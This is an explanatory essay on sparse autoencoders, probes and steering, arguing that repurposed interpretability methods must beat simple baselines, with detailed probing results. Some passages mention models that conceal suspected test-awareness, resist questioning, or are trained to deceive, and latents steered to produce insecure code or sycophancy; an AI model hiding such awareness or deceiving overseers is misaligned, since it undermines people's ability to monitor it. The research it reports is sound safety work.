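# Requiring repurposed alignment methods to beat baselines at their new task

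## Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering, and what repurposing means

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to notice when they do not. When an alignment method disappoints at the task it was built for, its supporters often propose using it for another. Other researchers then have to decide whether to accept the proposal at once, or only after someone has compared the method with the best simple alternative for the new task.

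Most of the published evidence on this question concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a language model's internal state as a short list of parts, many of which people can name. SAEs belong to interpretability, the branch of alignment research that studies models' internals as well as their outputs.

### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 entries.

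Many entries stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many entries. This works because only a few concepts turn up in any one stretch of text.

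An SAE tries to recover those directions. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a code z = ReLU(Ex + a), where E is a learned matrix, a is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code usually has far more entries than x, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The decoder then computes a reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b, which is a weighted sum of a few columns of the matrix D plus another offset. One entry of the code, together with its column of D, is a latent. (Many papers say "feature" instead.) Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

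‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. Nobody supplies labels or a list of concepts.

A two-number example shows how sparsity can discard information. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE has one latent along each axis. With both latents on, the code is (3, 1) and the reconstruction is exact. If only the largest entry is kept, the code and the reconstruction both become (3, 0), and the squared error is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 0)² = 1. The loss above is 4λ for the full code and 1 + 3λ for the trimmed one, so the trimmed code has the lower loss whenever λ is greater than 1. The second coordinate is then lost, and no method that uses only the reconstruction can recover it.

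Full-sized SAEs also lose information. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

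Training produces latents without labels, so researchers collect passages on which a latent is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To check the resulting label, they have a language model use it alone to predict how strongly the latent will respond to other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Cunningham and colleagues give the results for the first five latents of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. A label about the letter W scored 0.55 and one about legal terms scored 0.19. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the latent's responses.

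Even a good label fits a latent better at some activation levels than at others. In the experiment by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. That share was only 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when it was highly active. The label "Arabic script latent" is fair as long as nobody treats weak activation as a detection of Arabic script.

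### Probes, steering, and two kinds of access

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations with labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, for instance, the researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records an activation for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset c so that

p = σ(w · x + c)

comes out near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take the activation (3, 1) again, and suppose that the concept lies wholly in the second coordinate, with w = (0, 2) and c = −1. The probe gives σ(1), about 0.73, which counts as a yes. Run on the SAE's reconstruction (3, 0), the same probe gives σ(−1), about 0.27, a no. Real cases are rarely this stark, but this is the mechanism by which an SAE can lose to a probe that reads the raw activation.

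Probes also have a drawback because they require someone to know the concept beforehand and find labelled examples of it. With an SAE, the dictionary already exists, and the researcher searches it for one or a few latents that match the concept.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. The new activation is x′ = x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. With v = (0, 1) and α = 4, the activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 5). The direction can come from labelled examples, or it can be a latent's column in the decoder. In the second case, researchers often clamp the latent, holding it at a fixed value whatever the text. Clamping latent i at k adds (k − zᵢ) times its decoder column to the activation.

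*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent that was active on code with security holes. When this latent was clamped at five times its highest observed value, Claude completed a short C program with a buffer overflow, reserving one byte too few for a string, and left out the line that frees the memory. When a latent for sycophantic praise was clamped in the same way, Claude lavished compliments on a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without the clamp, it pointed out that the saying is old. These examples show that the latents affect behaviour in the direction their labels suggest. But they compare the clamped model with the unclamped one, not with a model simply told to write insecure code or to flatter the user.

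Telling the model is a black-box method because it uses only inputs and outputs. Probes, SAEs and steering are white-box methods, which also read or change the model's internals and so need access to its activations or weights. The distinction is a little less clear when the object of study is text instead of a model, because a researcher can look for patterns in the text by running it through any open model that already has an SAE.

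### The original hope and the missing answer key

Researchers hoped this work would let them make claims about a whole model, as well as detect single concepts or adjust single behaviours. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an Anthropic paper that preceded the SAE results, explains in a section on strategy that such claims would be possible if researchers could identify and enumerate every feature in the model. They might show that it contains no mechanism for deliberate deception, or catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. A partial list does not support claims about the whole model, because a dangerous feature may be missing from it. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that this strategy of listing every feature and checking whether each is safe depends on strong assumptions that are probably untrue.

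Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope that SAEs find a canonical set of units. Such a set would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Training a bigger SAE might fix that, but their test of atomicity makes this less promising. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that the first SAE's latents often split into smaller ones. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

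The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. This sparser code incurs a lower penalty, although the nine latents carry no more information than the six. A larger SAE can therefore learn less atomic latents. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all, but acknowledged that SAEs might still be useful without them.

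A latent can also miss some cases of the concept it seems to represent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault called feature absorption, in which a latent for words that start with S might activate on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%, because other latents cover those words instead.

SAEs are hard to evaluate because no one has a true list of a language model's concepts to compare an SAE's list against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether their SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, counted how often latents fired, checked reconstruction error, and experimented with toy models where they knew the correct answer.

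Later researchers mostly optimised reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, which can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly, by using a separate latent for every activation, and explain nothing. Their benchmark scores SAEs on eight measures, and they found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

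The replacement measures also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's measures. Two of them test how cleanly removing a few latents removes one concept, and at some settings their scores got worse during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable measure was a set of 113 classification tasks, which was also the closest of the six to an ordinary task with known right answers.

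Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in March 2025. They thought it clear that current SAEs were far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and they doubted that such a set exists. But an imperfect tool can still help someone find out whether a model is faking its good behaviour. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious ends, they should already make something new possible. So they chose a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with a well-implemented alternative on it.

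### When a new use counts as repurposing

Detection and steering were the natural places to start because Bricken and colleagues had listed both among the things a good decomposition would allow. Researchers would be able to monitor a network for a particular feature and change its behaviour predictably by altering feature values. Poor results on these two tasks therefore counted against the original programme as well as against SAEs as everyday tools. Templeton and colleagues had cautioned that they had shown only that their latents were plausibly useful for safety, not that they actually were.

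In one of several poor results for SAEs, Smith and colleagues found that they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere, but said SAEs might still help with auditing (investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour), hypothesis generation and debugging. Other supporters also moved towards discovery and data analysis. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) gave a general rationale for this shift in *Position*, arguing that SAEs suit the search for unknown concepts even if other methods beat them on known ones.

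Proposals like these are repurposing claims, meaning claims that a method which fell short of its original aim is worth using, unchanged, for a different task.

Claiming to have repurposed a method is therefore different from claiming to have improved it. Improved versions of SAEs include TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries as in the toy case above, and Gated, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, which alter the network, the activation function or the loss. If a Matryoshka SAE suffers less from feature absorption, then SAEs have become better at their existing purpose, and older SAEs are a sensible baseline. Someone who offers an improved SAE for a new task makes both claims, and each needs its own evidence.

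A new method is a separate case because it has no earlier failure that needs explaining, but whether a method counts as new is partly a matter of taste. For example, an SAE reconstructs the activation it starts from, while a transcoder uses the activation at one layer to construct the output of a later layer. Peng and colleagues count transcoders as SAEs for convenience. A success for transcoders then supports repurposing SAEs, though under a stricter definition it supports a related method with its own record.

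Supporters have some grounds to say that discovery is not a new purpose, since *Toy Models of Superposition* already discussed catching unknown dangers. But the 2022 hope depended on a complete list, which would have let researchers conclude that a danger was absent. The later proposals need only a list with some useful entries, which researchers can check by other means. Many other tools can also meet this much weaker requirement, including a language model that summarises the same text.

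## Why a new use needs its own comparison

Other tools can often do the tasks that later proposals suggest using SAEs for, so people can choose among them. Recommending one tool over the rest requires comparing it with them.

To recommend a method for a task is to tell people to use it in place of what they would otherwise use, or alongside it. The simplest well-made version of what they would otherwise use is the baseline. The value of the method is therefore a difference:

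value = (score with the method) − (score with the baseline),

where both sides have the same access to the model and spend about the same amount.

A detector's results alone don't show whether it improves on simpler methods. Suppose an SAE-based detector catches 90 of 100 harmful requests. If a list of forbidden words catches 88 with no more false alarms, the SAE detector catches only 2 more. If a linear probe catches 97, anyone who chooses the SAE detector misses 7 more harmful requests than they would with the probe.

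The subtraction also requires a task that other methods could attempt, as the interpretability researcher Sam Marks points out in the essay *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. Making a model more honest is one such task, but finding the circuit behind a behaviour (the internal mechanism that produces it) is not, because by definition only an interpretability method can do it.

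### What a success shows without a baseline

A success with no baseline is still evidence, but it can be very weak. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to the claim that SAEs add value on some new task, and then hears that an SAE did the task well. If the task is easy, a method that adds nothing will often do well too. Say that a success turns up 90% of the time if the method adds value and 70% of the time if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

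(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%.

The researcher has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the news is that the SAE beat a good baseline, and that this happens 60% of the time if the method adds value and 10% of the time if it does not. The same formula gives

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

A valuable method succeeds at the new task 90% of the time but beats the baselines only 60% of the time. Beating the baselines is still stronger evidence of value, because a valuable method is six times as likely to do so as one without value, but only about 1.3 times as likely to succeed at the task.

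On the same assumptions, failing to beat the baseline lowers the researcher's estimate from 20% to 10%, but that shouldn't settle the matter. Smith and colleagues wrote of their own negative result that no single failure was a strong reason to change one's mind, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs best.

Another researcher made this argument about SHIFT, a technique Marks and co-workers built to stop a classifier of professional biographies from relying on gender. SHIFT finds the parts of a model that seem related to gender and switches them off, and it worked. The researcher then showed that deleting the gendered words from the biographies gave similar results. Marks agreed with the criticism and separated two questions, whether a method works as intended and whether it outperforms other techniques. The original success was evidence about the first question, since switching those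 parts off might have left enough traces of gender for the classifier to learn it anyway, but it did not show that anyone needed SHIFT for the job. Marks thinks people often underrate the second question.

### Choosing the use after a failure

Smith and colleagues compared their position to having a hammer and looking for a nail. Most repurposing claims begin this way. Many people have already invested in the method, and its supporters can search many tasks for one where it does well. Published results are likely to come from the tasks where it looked good.

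Suppose supporters try an SAE on ten tasks and it adds nothing on any of them. On each task, there is a 5% chance that it appears to beat the baseline anyway, perhaps because the test set was small or the baseline was badly tuned. The chance of at least one such false win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the supporters publish only the task they won, readers will think the chance of a fluke was 5%.

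A win is weaker evidence when supporters can choose which task to report. Suppose a researcher names one task in advance and gives the SAE a 20% chance of adding value on it. If the chance of a win is 60% when the SAE adds value and 5% when it doesn't, a win raises the 20% to 75%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the SAE adds value on exactly one of ten tasks, and supporters report whichever task they win. They would have a win to report about 75% of the time if the value exists and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Hearing of a win then raises the 20% to only 32%, even though the published experiment may look identical.

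In principle, the supporters can fix this with little effort by repeating the winning task on fresh data. The risk of a fluke is then 5% again because they are testing only one task. A worthless method would pass both stages about 2% of the time (0.40 × 0.05).

It also helps to have a good reason, given in advance, for expecting a win. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that interpretability methods are unlikely to win on problems that researchers can observe in a model's outputs, because ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing those. They have a better chance where something blocks the ordinary approach. Marks gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays in which all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. The classifier learns to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data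 might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. If a reason like this raises the starting belief from 20% to 50%, a win over a baseline (at 60% and 10%, as before) raises it to 86%.

But reasons given in advance can be wrong, so a good reason makes a task worth testing but can't replace the test. Smith and colleagues expected that a probe using only a few SAE latents would ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so would hold up better on data from a different source. It held up worse, and afterwards they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have won.

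### Different claims need different comparisons

A paper about a repurposed SAE may claim that people should use the SAE, that it reveals things they would otherwise miss, or that its latents reflect something real in the model. A result that supports one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

A claim that a method is useful needs a comparison with the best simple alternative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, turns this into a rule called method minimalism. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and add complexity only once these have failed. The team considers baselines crucial when a project's contribution is a method. It applies the rule even to problems chosen because only an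 interpretability method seemed likely to work, since that guess may be wrong.

If the claim is that a tool gives investigators information they would otherwise lack, the right comparison is between the same investigator with and without the tool. The gain in score is called uplift. Suppose an investigator finds the hidden behaviour in 12 of 20 altered models by chatting with them, and in 15 when also given an SAE. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and it would be the same even if using the SAE alone found only 5. The investigators being compared have to be equally skilled, because a good one can do well with a poor tool. A person who investigates the same model twice remembers the first attempt, so a human study needs matched people or matched models. With AI investigators, researchers can start a new copy.

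When the claim is that a method has found real structure, the comparison is a random control, which means running the same procedure with something random in place of the learned part. Marks's favourite example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. On a photograph of a bird, they pick out its outline, eye and beak. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about birds, and the maps looked just as convincing. The technique was probably doing little more than finding edges. A similar result has raised doubts about SAEs. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, describes a 2025 paper in which training SAEs and automatically labelling their latents seemed to work as well on untrained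 language models as on trained ones, though agarriga suspects that the automatic labelling is more to blame than the SAEs.

Passing one of these tests doesn't mean passing the others. A latent can beat every random control and still be a worse detector than a probe. A method can also beat its baseline for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. Marks worries that SHIFT may be just a complicated way of deleting words, as saliency maps were a complicated way of finding edges, and will keep that concern until someone shows a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

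### The terms of a fair test

Marks asks interpretability researchers to beat other methods "in a fair fight", and *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* gives an example. Suppose a technique for making a model more honest uses the model's internals and a set of examples about honesty. The comparison should include telling the model to be honest, putting some of the examples in the prompt, and training the model further on them. Further training changes the model's weights, which is fair because anyone using the technique must already have access to the internals. If the technique uses a thousand labelled examples, comparing it only with methods that get none would be unfair.

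It is harder to give two methods equal effort than equal data. Researchers tend to work much longer on their own method than on the baseline, and that difference may decide the result. In one comparison on finding patterns in text, an SAE-based method beat the baseline at first but only tied with it once the baseline was improved. Marks's standard is to beat the best baseline that exists, including any the researcher has never heard of. Nobody can be certain of having met that standard, so a win should count as provisional until other people have had a chance to look for a stronger baseline.

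The method being tested deserves the same care. When Smith and colleagues got disappointing results, they suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they retrained them before drawing conclusions. They also reported that their test was slightly unfair to SAEs. They had used SAEs to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, then cleaned the data for every method, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs too. However, they thought they could plausibly have found the same faults without SAEs, given more time.

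A tool's cost includes the cost of building it. Suppose training an SAE costs as much as paying an investigator for 1,000 hours, and the SAE cuts each investigation from ten hours to five. It recovers its training cost after 200 investigations. If someone else has already released the SAE, it saves time from the first investigation. Google DeepMind's team similarly notes that what counts as a simple method depends on what a researcher already has.

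The methods should be compared on held-out data, which nobody used to train or adjust any of them. This is especially important for SAEs because they offer so many latents to choose from. If a researcher searches 10,000 latents for one that matches a concept, and each irrelevant latent has a 0.1% chance of looking good on a small test set, about ten will look good by luck. Trying fifty prompts and reporting the best creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

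#### Which alternatives to allow

Even a comparison on equal terms must specify which alternatives are allowed. Marks distinguishes a fair fight from a "no holds barred" contest, which allows anything a practitioner could do. SHIFT was tested in a fair fight, where every professor in the training data was male, every nurse was female, and no one could collect more biographies. In practice, someone could collect or write biographies that separate gender from profession, and Marks concedes that SHIFT would certainly lose to that approach.

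A rule that excludes a strong rival is reasonable if it copies a restriction people will really face, as in the hospital example. Google DeepMind's team describes another such rule, for researchers preparing for AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge. They can practise on a current model whose outputs no human may read and only a weaker model may see. Without such a justification, the baseline loses because of the rule, and researchers learn very little from the comparison.

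Tools are hardest to test on tasks with no known answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of why a model behaved as it did, points out that people need interpretability tools most where no other method can check the answer. In the system cards it publishes about its models, for example, Anthropic uses such tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. No one knows the right answer in these cases, so no one can score the tools. The paper proposes testing them on questions of the same form that do have known answers. Anyone could answer the paper's own questions by changing the prompt and running the model again, so doing well on them is of no direct use, but doing badly is a bad sign for the harder cases. How much a good score means depends on how closely the causes researchers can check this way resemble the ones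 they want the tools to find.

### What follows when a simple baseline does well

If a simple method matches or beats an SAE in a fair test, people might draw a conclusion about SAEs or about interpretability in general. Marks discussed this on X with two members of Google DeepMind's team, and later copied the exchange into the comments under the post by Smith and colleagues.

Marks thinks good baselines should make people less impressed by the task, and so give the SAE less credit for doing it. Good baselines should also convince people that interpretability beats other approaches on fewer tasks than they thought, and so is less important as a whole.

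Whether a strong baseline counts more against interpretability in general or against one interpretability method depends on the baseline. In an auditing game, where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, semantic search (searching the training data by meaning) worked well as a baseline, and Marks took this almost entirely as a sign that interpretability is less needed. In another case, researchers found that linear probes could expose accidental patterns in a dataset, as SAEs had. Marks thinks this mostly moves credit from SAEs to a different interpretability method. But Marks counts a probe as interpretability only if someone uses the direction it finds. A probe that just sorts prompts into harmful and harmless is ordinary machine learning, so when an SAE loses to one, the result should count against the need for interpretability in general.

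Marks therefore disagreed with Smith and colleagues, who had drawn a lesson mainly about SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise much better to new kinds of data. On this view, the detection experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Marks thought the arguments for that idea were somewhat weak to begin with, and was glad that someone had tested it.

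Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if SAEs are to be justified on practical grounds, a probe doing the task better counts against them. Nanda would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but took the size of the gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda also denied changing course because of this one experiment. Several other attempts had failed, SAEs had shown many technical faults, and their few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, agreed with most of what Marks had written. Conmy had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, and also thought SAEs were underperforming given how much the field had invested in them.

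Marks and Nanda are partly arguing about different claims. Nanda's position suits someone who wants to detect harmful requests, because the reason the SAE lost doesn't matter for that purpose. But losing to a probe is poor evidence for or against the latents being real concepts, so Marks's position is the better one for someone asking that question.

Tom McGrath, who opened the exchange, cared less about either question than about learning something new, which McGrath thought only unsupervised methods (those that work without labels) can do. A later commenter, apparently another member of the DeepMind team, compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sometimes draw the boundaries between groups in odd places. The commenter said SAEs may help with a first look at a model, but it is still unclear whether they generate hypotheses better than other techniques do, including ones that don't need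 access to the model's internals.

Marks was happy with the comparison to clustering and already treated SAEs that way, but disagreed about which uses would be most valuable. Marks expects perhaps 35% of interpretability's value to come from discovering unexpected problems, and most of the rest from controlling something researchers already know about when they have no data that isolates it, as SHIFT does with gender. Another commenter asked whether this situation would often arise if people put as much effort into creating the missing data as they put into interpretability. This is probably the most important open question about this use.

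### Objections

#### Young methods face mature baselines

SAEs for language models date from about 2023, while people have been training linear classifiers for decades. Comparing the new method with older baselines this early is still fair, because the baselines often take little effort to build. Google DeepMind reports that when Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising its safety tests, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite the field's years of work on them.

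As early as May 2024, the essay *EIS XIII* objected that Anthropic's SAE research had "yet to demonstrate practical usefulness over baselines". Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity. It now regrets not asking for comparisons with baselines sooner, and believes it would have progressed much faster if it had used practical tasks instead.

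The objection does support further research. A method can be worth developing before it is worth using, and a comparison also helps in deciding whether to develop it, because it shows how far the method has to go. Marks compares this to the search for a truth serum. Some neuroscientists have long hoped to develop a strong one, but as far as Marks knows, nothing inspired by neuroscience works better than alcohol. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether the field needs only a few more insights or is nowhere near. A win on even a toy task would suggest that it is close. A near miss would also have encouraged Smith and colleagues, as long as the SAE was doing something clearly different from the baseline.

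#### Black-box methods may stop working

Asking a model why it did something is a strong baseline today, but it may work less well on a more capable model that is concealing something. Future models may also reason in a form that people cannot read. So a white-box method that loses to this baseline now could still be the only one that works later. Marks shares this concern in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* and wants methods for eliciting secrets that work equally well on models of any size.

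Researchers can test part of this now by running both methods on a series of increasingly capable models, or on models trained to resist questioning. Suppose questioning succeeds on 90%, then 75%, then 50% of cases as the models improve, while the SAE stays at 60%. The SAE would lose the first two comparisons, but there would still be a good case for it. If the SAE instead falls from 60% to 40% to 20%, the objection fails by its own standard.

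A method and its baseline can depend on the same shortcut, and only a case where the shortcut is unavailable can show whether they do. Supporters therefore can't replace the experiment with an argument that the baseline will obviously fail on harder cases while their method has no reason to. Marks considered this defence of SHIFT and found it shaky, because if SHIFT works only by, in effect, deleting gendered words, it will fail wherever deletion fails.

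#### A tool can add to a baseline without replacing it

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a natural division of labour, in which behavioural tests elicit a model's behaviour and interpretability is used to investigate its causes. Testing the two against each other would miss the benefit of having both, so the comparison should measure uplift, which is how much interpretability adds to behavioural tests alone.

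A method that finds problems a baseline missed still needs to be compared with other ways of finding them. Suppose a baseline finds 80 of 100 problems and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds 60, of which 15 are ones the baseline missed. Together they find 95, so the SAE seems to add 15. But the investigator could have used the same effort to rerun the baseline with different prompts, which might have found 8 more. The SAE's advantage would then be only 7. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for detection and could not design a combination of SAEs and baselines that consistently outperformed a combination of baselines alone.

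#### Some people want understanding for its own sake

Some people study a model's internals without aiming to beat a baseline. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, addressed as Richard in the thread, argues that looking for payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But they think its appeal draws in more researchers than its value warrants.

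Yogesh's 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* complains more specifically that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying internals, then have to compete with black-box methods that avoid it. Yogesh argues that if only the methods that win are kept, the field will select for whatever improved a metric, and researchers will stop asking separately whether anyone learned something about the model. Yogesh would rather they committed either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

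This seems right as a warning about how a field distributes its attention, because a field that funded only winning methods would probably lose some good science. But users would also bear the extra burden Yogesh describes, so any comparison meant to advise them should include it.

Others doubt that the two aims differ so much. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that interpretability is more than analysis, because its best techniques tend to be ones that people can use to improve models directly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to judge its work by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside interpretability research, though they say they do not mean to downplay exploration.

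If a repurposed method loses to a baseline at its new task and a supporter replies that the real aim was understanding, the supporter has dropped the claim that the method is good at the task and made a different one. The new claim needs its own evidence, but a comparison with a baseline may not be the right kind. For projects that aim at understanding, Google DeepMind's team asks mainly for a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply.

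## Detecting a known concept, compared with linear probes

Detection is the easiest of the proposed uses to test, because labelled datasets contain the right answers and the linear probe is an existing baseline that takes little compute. The usual SAE-based alternative is a sparse probe, a linear classifier that takes a handful of SAE latents as input instead of the whole activation.

### How a sparse probe works

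Suppose a researcher trains an ordinary linear probe on a thousand prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The probe has one weight for each of the several thousand entries in an activation, so papers on this subject call it a dense probe.

For a sparse probe, the researcher first passes each prompt's activation (often the one at the last token) through the SAE's encoder, which gives a code z with perhaps 131,000 entries. For each latent i, the researcher computes

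dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ on harmful prompts − mean of zᵢ on harmless prompts|,

keeps the k latents with the largest differences, and trains a linear classifier on those alone. A latent that averages 2.1 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones has a difference of 1.8, so it ranks above one that averages 4.0 and 3.5. This procedure uses the labels twice, to choose the latents and to weight them. The SAE was trained without labels, but the detector still needs them.

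Researchers usually score both probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Researchers hoped sparse probes would beat dense probes on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training data. Few expected them to win on data like the training data, because an SAE discards some information that a dense probe can use. Smith and colleagues explain this hope by dividing what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, and enough data removes it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original source but not elsewhere, as when only the harmless prompts contain questions. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can combine many weak spurious correlations. With only a few latents, a sparse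 probe can use fewer such correlations, so it should rely mostly on true signal if its latents represent concepts such as violence or danger.

One weakness of this argument is that a spurious pattern can have its own latent. If question marks separate the two classes well, the procedure will select the question-mark latent among the first.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues ran their test, published in March 2025, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same source, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other datasets. The out-of-distribution examples included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked harmful.

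The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did nearly as well on validation, but it was distinctly worse out of distribution, where it was supposed to have the advantage.

Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch gave similar results.

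To see where the loss came from, the team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes could use everything the SAE preserved, so any deficit came from information it had lost. With the original SAEs, reconstruction lowered probe performance by only about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 out of distribution. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the out-of-distribution drop was still 0.039. So part of the loss occurs before anyone selects a few latents. The team suggested several other causes, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and guessed that more than one contributed.

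The baseline scored 0.999, though, which left an SAE almost no room to do better. The result is good evidence that an SAE is unnecessary for this detector, but weaker evidence about concepts that dense probes have trouble detecting.

In the same post, the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Besides its own probing result, it cited other groups' poor results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). It planned to work instead on model diffing, which looks for differences between two models, and on models deliberately trained to deceive. It would consider returning to SAEs if someone made significant progress on their core faults or found an especially important and tractable direction. It recommended that researchers who continued with SAEs prioritize studying why they fail at practical tasks over further improving reconstruction at a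 given sparsity.

### 113 datasets and a toolbox of baselines

A single task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included telling whether a headline had run on the front page, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a place was in Manhattan.

They measured how much SAE probes would add to a practitioner's existing toolbox of five ordinary classifiers, ranging from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the classifier with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents to the toolbox and repeated the process.

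Having an extra method to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.86 on the test data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. Someone choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.03 on the test data. In ordinary conditions, this procedure chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

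SAEs were supposed to help more when data was poor, so the team tried four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** as few as 5% of examples in one class.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data:** eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language.

Validation scores would have been misleading in the last two conditions, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse on the shifted data.

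In one failure, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The latent's label was accurate for English, but the AUC fell because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

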